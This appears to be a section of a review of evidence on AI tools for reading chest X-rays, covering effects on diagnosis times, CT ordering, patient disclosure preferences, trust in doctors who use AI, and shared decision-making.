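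In an earlier study by members of the same team, radiographers reported chest X-rays immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The study included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it suggests that same-day access to a CT scan can matter more than a report that arrives 13 hours sooner.

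Other studies compared care before and after hospitals introduced AI, and usually can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes made at the same time. Woznitza and colleagues describe a Scottish evaluation in which the average time to lung cancer treatment was 51 days with AI and 58 without. The hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a member of staff to guide patients through the pathway. The new arrangements cost an extra £3.59 per X-ray. At another UK hospital trust, which also redesigned its pathway extensively, the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6.

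For brain CT, *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* cites a single-hospital comparison in which the average stay for patients with bleeding inside the skull fell from 10.9 days to 9.6 after AI triage began. It has the same weakness. Urgent treatment for a bleed can also follow a report much sooner than treatment for a suspected lung cancer.

Doctors may order more or fewer CT scans in hospital than they say they would in a simulation. A real request may mean radiation for the patient, a phone call to a busy department and hours of waiting, which could discourage them from scanning. But a real patient can die from a missed pneumothorax, which may make them more willing to scan. At the bedside, they can also check an AI result by repeating an examination, using ultrasound or watching the patient for a few hours.

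The Turkish survey and the Korean trial differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate these influences. The survey tested emergency physicians, half of them general practitioners, on a single disease with an AI that was always right. The trial tested trainee radiologists on many diseases with an AI that raised frequent false alarms. Any of these differences could explain why intended CT requests rose in the survey while CT use didn't improve in the trial.

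Some new trials won't fill this gap. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* is the protocol for LuAna, a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups of participants start using the AI at different times. The trial tests whether AI helps general practitioners, but its primary outcome is how accurately they read the X-rays, judged against expert radiologists' readings.

Counting tests and treatments wouldn't be enough to judge whether AI helped, because a rise in CT scans could mean better care or more needless care. Suppose an emergency department orders 40 extra scans after introducing AI. Ten of them reveal a pneumothorax that the doctor had missed, and four of those patients need a drain or a longer stay. Researchers would have to weigh the benefit to those four against the 36 scans that changed nobody's treatment. They would also have to count the patients whom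 doctors sent home with a pneumothorax because the AI had marked nothing.

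## Effects on conversations with patients

A doctor who wants a CT scan because AI marked something on a chest X-ray has to explain the reason to the patient. That explanation may affect whether the patient agrees to the scan, trusts the doctor and understands how uncertain the finding is. There appear to be no published observations of doctors discussing AI results on chest X-rays with patients. The available evidence comes from surveys, interviews, imagined consultations and consultations with actors, mostly in other areas of medicine.

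### Where AI can enter a consultation

If software marks a possible nodule on the chest X-ray of a 60-year-old with a cough, the clinic doctor has to decide whether to mention the software, and whether to show the marked image or describe the finding in words. If the radiologist thinks the mark is only a blood vessel, the doctor may have to explain why the report and the software differ. The doctor also has to tell the patient how likely cancer is and agree with them on a next step, such as a CT scan, another X-ray in six weeks or no further tests.

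The AI's score is not necessarily the chance of cancer, so it is more useful to tell the patient what happened to similar people. In the LungIMPACT trial, for example, expert reviewers recommended a CT scan for a nodule in some patients after the AI and the original report disagreed about their X-rays. About one in 11 of these patients turned out to have cancer, and a doctor could tell this to a patient in the same position.

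*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) proposes a short script for conversations with patients. The doctor says what the tool estimated, confirms that someone has checked the inputs, and mentions any way the patient differs from the people the tool was tested on. The patient then explains the plan in their own words, which can reveal confusion about probabilities or follow-up.

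Radiologists rarely discuss X-rays with patients, because they usually send a report to the doctor who requested the X-ray. If the report doesn't mention the AI, that doctor may not know it was used. An emergency doctor may have to explain the X-ray before there is a report, to a patient who is frightened and short of breath. Some emergency doctors also can't show the patient the AI's marks, because their hospital shows AI results only to radiologists and radiographers.

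### What patients want to know

Most patients say they want to know when AI has analysed their scans. *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (McGhee, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 226 people who were about to have an outpatient CT or MRI scan at a US hospital. Two-thirds knew little or nothing about AI in medicine, but 90% agreed that they should be told if AI was applied to their images, and 91% that they should be told its result. If the doctor disagreed with the AI, 91% wanted the report to explain why.

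The survey's wording may have inflated some of these figures. On one question, respondents who favoured disclosure had to choose "Yes, patients deserve to know". Another asked how a doctor who disagreed with the AI should proceed. About half chose an answer in which the doctor kept the AI result from the patient, and the other half chose "other", since no listed answer included telling the patient. The researchers also didn't record how many people declined to take part.

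Patients who want to know about AI do not necessarily oppose it. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), 59% of nearly 13,000 patients supported using it to analyse X-rays. But 66% of McGhee and colleagues' respondents would refuse a screening scan that only an AI would read.

Patients are more divided in interviews. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), one patient compared the doctor's AI to a plumber's tools, which customers don't ask about. Another wanted to be told about the AI because it might have influenced the doctor's opinion. In *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study of heart care, some patients wanted reassurance that the technology was safe and certified, while others cared only about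 the result.

Radiologists also disagree about whether patients should be informed about AI. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists at hospitals in the Netherlands and Switzerland for *From resistance to reliance*. Ten thought that patients should be informed, while five saw no need if a radiologist reviewed the result.

Clinicians can tell patients briefly that they used AI. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025) found that telling patients AI had helped to write a message didn't greatly reduce their satisfaction, and that they preferred the shortest of the statements tested. Patients may want a fuller explanation of AI's role in reading an X-ray, though, because a possible tumour is more worrying than a message.

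None of these studies measured how often doctors tell patients about AI on chest X-rays. The protocol for the evaluation of chest AI in England, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, includes interviews with patients about whether and how they were told about the AI. Interviewers would give a short explanation to anyone who hadn't known about it.

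### Do patients think less of doctors who use AI?

Patients may lose some respect for doctors who use a computer to help make a diagnosis. Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013), in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, ran three experiments with written scenarios. Participants rated a doctor who made a diagnosis unaided more positively than one who used a computerised aid, but not more positively than one who asked an expert colleague. They therefore seemed to object to the computer rather than to the doctor seeking help. People who believed more strongly that they controlled their own health felt more negative about computer-aided care.

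Several newer experiments, also using hypothetical scenarios, found broadly similar results. In one, Moritz Reis and colleagues showed more than 1,200 people fictitious advertisements for family doctors, according to AlphaGalileo's *Reservations about physicians who use artificial intelligence*. HealthDay's *Survey Reveals Public Has Negative Perceptions of Physicians Using AI* reports that mentioning AI for diagnosis lowered the doctor's average trustworthiness score from 3.88 to 3.62 and participants' average willingness to make an appointment from 3.61 to 3.16. Even mentioning AI for administrative work lowered both. These effects may be smaller in a real consultation, where patients have much more to judge a doctor by than an advertisement.

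The effect also depends on the situation and on what participants are asked. In *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* (2024), decision support lowered trust in a high-risk case but not in a low-risk one. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (2026), participants had less trust in clinicians who used AI to make predictions, but said they were just as likely to follow the advice.

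*How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* (2023) found that participants were more satisfied with doctors who followed a computer's advice than with doctors who overrode it. Shaffer and colleagues made a different comparison, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Patients may prefer a doctor who doesn't need a computer, yet expect a doctor who has consulted one to follow its advice. If so, a doctor who has told a patient about an AI mark may feel pressure to accept it, in addition to any fear of legal blame.

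Patients' view of a clinician's skill may also depend on how the AI becomes involved. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg and showed them a video of a technician at work. Participants rated the technician as more expert when an AI checked the scan automatically than when the technician asked the AI for help or worked without it. Patients may therefore doubt a doctor's skill less when software analyses every chest X-ray than when they see the doctor ask it for help.

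### The type and timing of AI support

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak et al., 2026) reports two larger experiments that tested which uses of AI lower trust. The researchers recruited 489 people in Germany for the first and 570 for the second. Participants imagined being the patient in four eye consultations: a screening visit, an emergency, a risk assessment and a follow-up appointment. Each person read about only one way of using AI across all four consultations.

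In the first experiment, the doctor used either no AI, a descriptive AI that highlighted features in images of the eye, or a diagnostic AI that also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment also varied whether the doctor looked at the AI output together with the images or after making an independent assessment. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7, including one for how far they thought the doctor would overlook their individual circumstances.

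| Doctor's use of AI | Trust in the decision, first experiment | Trust in the decision, second experiment | Individual circumstances overlooked, second experiment | Willingness to follow advice, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 5.17 | 2.93 | 5.54 |
| Descriptive, with the images | 5.37 | 5.51 | 2.79 | 5.89 |
| Diagnostic, with the images | 5.00 | 4.87 | 3.46 | 5.38 |
| Descriptive, after own assessment | not tested | 5.54 | 2.89 | 5.84 |
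| Diagnostic, after own assessment | not tested | 5.35 | 3.07 | 5.67 |

When the doctor saw the AI output with the images, participants trusted the decision less if the AI had suggested a diagnosis than if it had only described the images. The gap was 0.37 points in the first experiment and 0.64 in the second. When the doctor made an assessment before seeing the AI output, the gap shrank to 0.19 points, which could be due to chance. In the second experiment, participants trusted a doctor with descriptive AI significantly more than one with no AI, so using AI doesn't always reduce trust.

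The effect on willingness to follow the advice was weaker. The first experiment found no significant differences. In the second, willingness was lower with diagnostic AI seen alongside the images than with either form of descriptive AI, but not significantly lower than with no AI. Every consultation ended with a worrying result that needed action, so participants may have wanted to follow the advice to be safe. They might react differently to a doctor who used AI to tell them that nothing was wrong.

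Participants' average age was about 25, and roughly 70% were women, so they differed from many people who have chest X-rays. They also never learned what the AI had found or whether the doctor agreed with it. When the doctor assessed the images first, the doctor also shared that assessment with the patient before looking at the AI output. Some participants said this was what reassured them. A radiologist who follows the same order out of the patient's sight may gain no trust from it unless someone tells the patient.

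On a chest X-ray, a box around a shadow resembles descriptive AI and a label such as "pneumothorax" is closer to diagnostic AI, but many products show both. The order of clinician and AI readings that reassures patients isn't necessarily the most accurate. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice tended to follow less of it, including when it was right.

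### Showing the image and explaining a disagreement

An X-ray marked by AI could help a patient understand why the doctor wants another scan, but the closest studies are about other tests. In *Patient views on asthma diagnosis and how a clinical decision support system could help* (2022), patients welcomed the idea of looking at the software's screen with their doctor, though one warned that it wouldn't work with an overworked doctor who made no eye contact. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025), a study of computerised interpretation of heart tracings, most clinicians said that patients generally don't see their tracing. One clinician had found that explanations usually made patients more anxious.

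A patient can't tell whether the AI has marked the right place. Heat maps often highlight the wrong area, so a doctor needs to check the mark before using it as an illustration. Patients who have seen a coloured patch over their lung may find it hard to believe that the patch means nothing, although nobody seems to have tested this.

Most of McGhee and colleagues' respondents wanted an explanation of every disagreement between the reader and the AI. If they disagreed as often as in the LungIMPACT trial, a doctor who saw 20 patients with chest X-rays would have about six disagreements to explain, most of which would probably need no action. A hospital could ask doctors to discuss only disagreements that might change the next step, but it would then withhold information that many patients say they want.

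People who had consulted an AI about their own symptoms rarely sided with it when its assessment differed from their doctor's, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026). Most asked for clarification, reconsidered the AI's answer in light of the doctor's explanation or saw another doctor.

### AI advice and shared decisions

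Lawton and colleagues' simulated consultations with actors, about insulin for diabetes or caesarean birth, also tested how different forms of AI advice affect shared decisions. In this project, Shared CAIRE, 21 clinicians held 63 consultations, either without AI or with one of five simulated versions. Three versions gave advice to the clinician: one gave a recommendation, one gave relevant information without a recommendation, and one gave both. The other two had already talked with the patient, and in one of these the AI and the patient had agreed on a decision, which the clinician could approve or reject. The researchers deliberately made some of the AI's recommendations conflict with clinical guidance or oversimplify the patient's situation.

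Clinicians generally preferred the AI to give information without a recommendation. Some used its figures to explain the options, and one used the screen to show a patient the risks of starting insulin. Recommendations could make a complex choice look simple. For example, one clinician objected that the AI had ignored a patient's trauma from a previous birth, which was an important reason to consider a caesarean. Another felt pressured to start insulin when they would otherwise have continued with lifestyle changes. Every clinician who was given a decision that the AI and the patient had already agreed on chose to see the patient before approving it.

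For a chest X-ray, an AI tool that gave only information would show a nodule's position, its growth since the last image and the share of similar patients who have cancer. A frail patient who wouldn't want surgery could then discuss with the clinician whether a CT scan was worthwhile. An instruction to order the scan would leave less room for that discussion.

The actors playing patients reported that clinicians hadn't mentioned the AI in 41 of 53 consultations. This understates how often clinicians disclosed the AI when they had it, because the 53 appear to include consultations without AI. Some clinicians thought that mentioning it would disrupt the conversation or make the patient doubt them, especially if they disagreed with the AI. Most of the actors didn't mind not being told, but a few wondered what else the clinician had withheld. Real patients may mind more, because their own health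 is at stake.

Lawton and colleagues recommend leaving disclosure to clinicians' judgment, but with guidance on critical decisions where they should always tell the patient. That would give patients less disclosure than most of McGhee and colleagues' respondents wanted. The project can't show which form of AI leads to better shared decisions. Independent clinicians agreed with the outcome in 73% of their reviews, but the white paper doesn't give separate figures for each form.

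None of these studies compares how radiologists, emergency doctors and ward doctors discuss AI with patients, or how trainees and consultants do. The Shared CAIRE clinicians ranged from trainees to consultants, but were too few to compare reliably. In Schaffernak and colleagues' experiments, the effects of AI type and timing didn't differ detectably between the emergency and the other consultations. However, all four consultations were imagined visits to eye doctors, so the result is weak evidence about differences between hospital departments.

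### Does the time saved go to patients?

Supporters of medical AI often hope that it will give doctors more time with patients. The University of York's *Doctor Says No* describes this as possible, depending on how hospitals introduce the technology. All 18 radiologists interviewed by Chupetlovska and colleagues considered time savings important. Some hoped to spend more time on difficult cases and on discussing results with colleagues and patients, but one thought departments might instead need fewer radiologists.

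Researchers have found that AI can help radiologists read chest X-rays faster, but have not shown that radiologists then talk with patients for longer. Over 40 X-rays, the time saved would total one minute in Shin and colleagues' study of reading times and about 19 minutes in Huang and colleagues' study, which used AI drafts. Neither result shows what the radiologists did with that time, and they may have used it to read more X-rays.

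The 19 minutes a radiologist saves help the emergency doctor who talks to the patients only if reports arrive sooner or the hospital moves staff to the emergency department. The emergency doctor may even need more time, to explain what the AI found and why someone disagreed with it. If 12 of those 40 patients each needed a two-minute explanation, this would add 24 minutes, more than the drafts had saved.

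A health professional interviewed for *A qualitative Interview Study Investigating Patient, Health Professional, and Developer Perspectives* (2025) was concerned about how much time clinicians would spend explaining AI alerts. *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* (Habli, Sujan and Lawton, 2024) argues that a clinician who checks every AI output repeats much of the work they would have done without AI, which reduces its benefit.

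A hospital could test the claim by randomly choosing the days on which the AI is switched on, as the LungIMPACT trial did with prioritisation, and recording how long doctors spend with patients. It would also need to record what they discuss, since a consultation could be longer only because the doctor had to explain a false alert.
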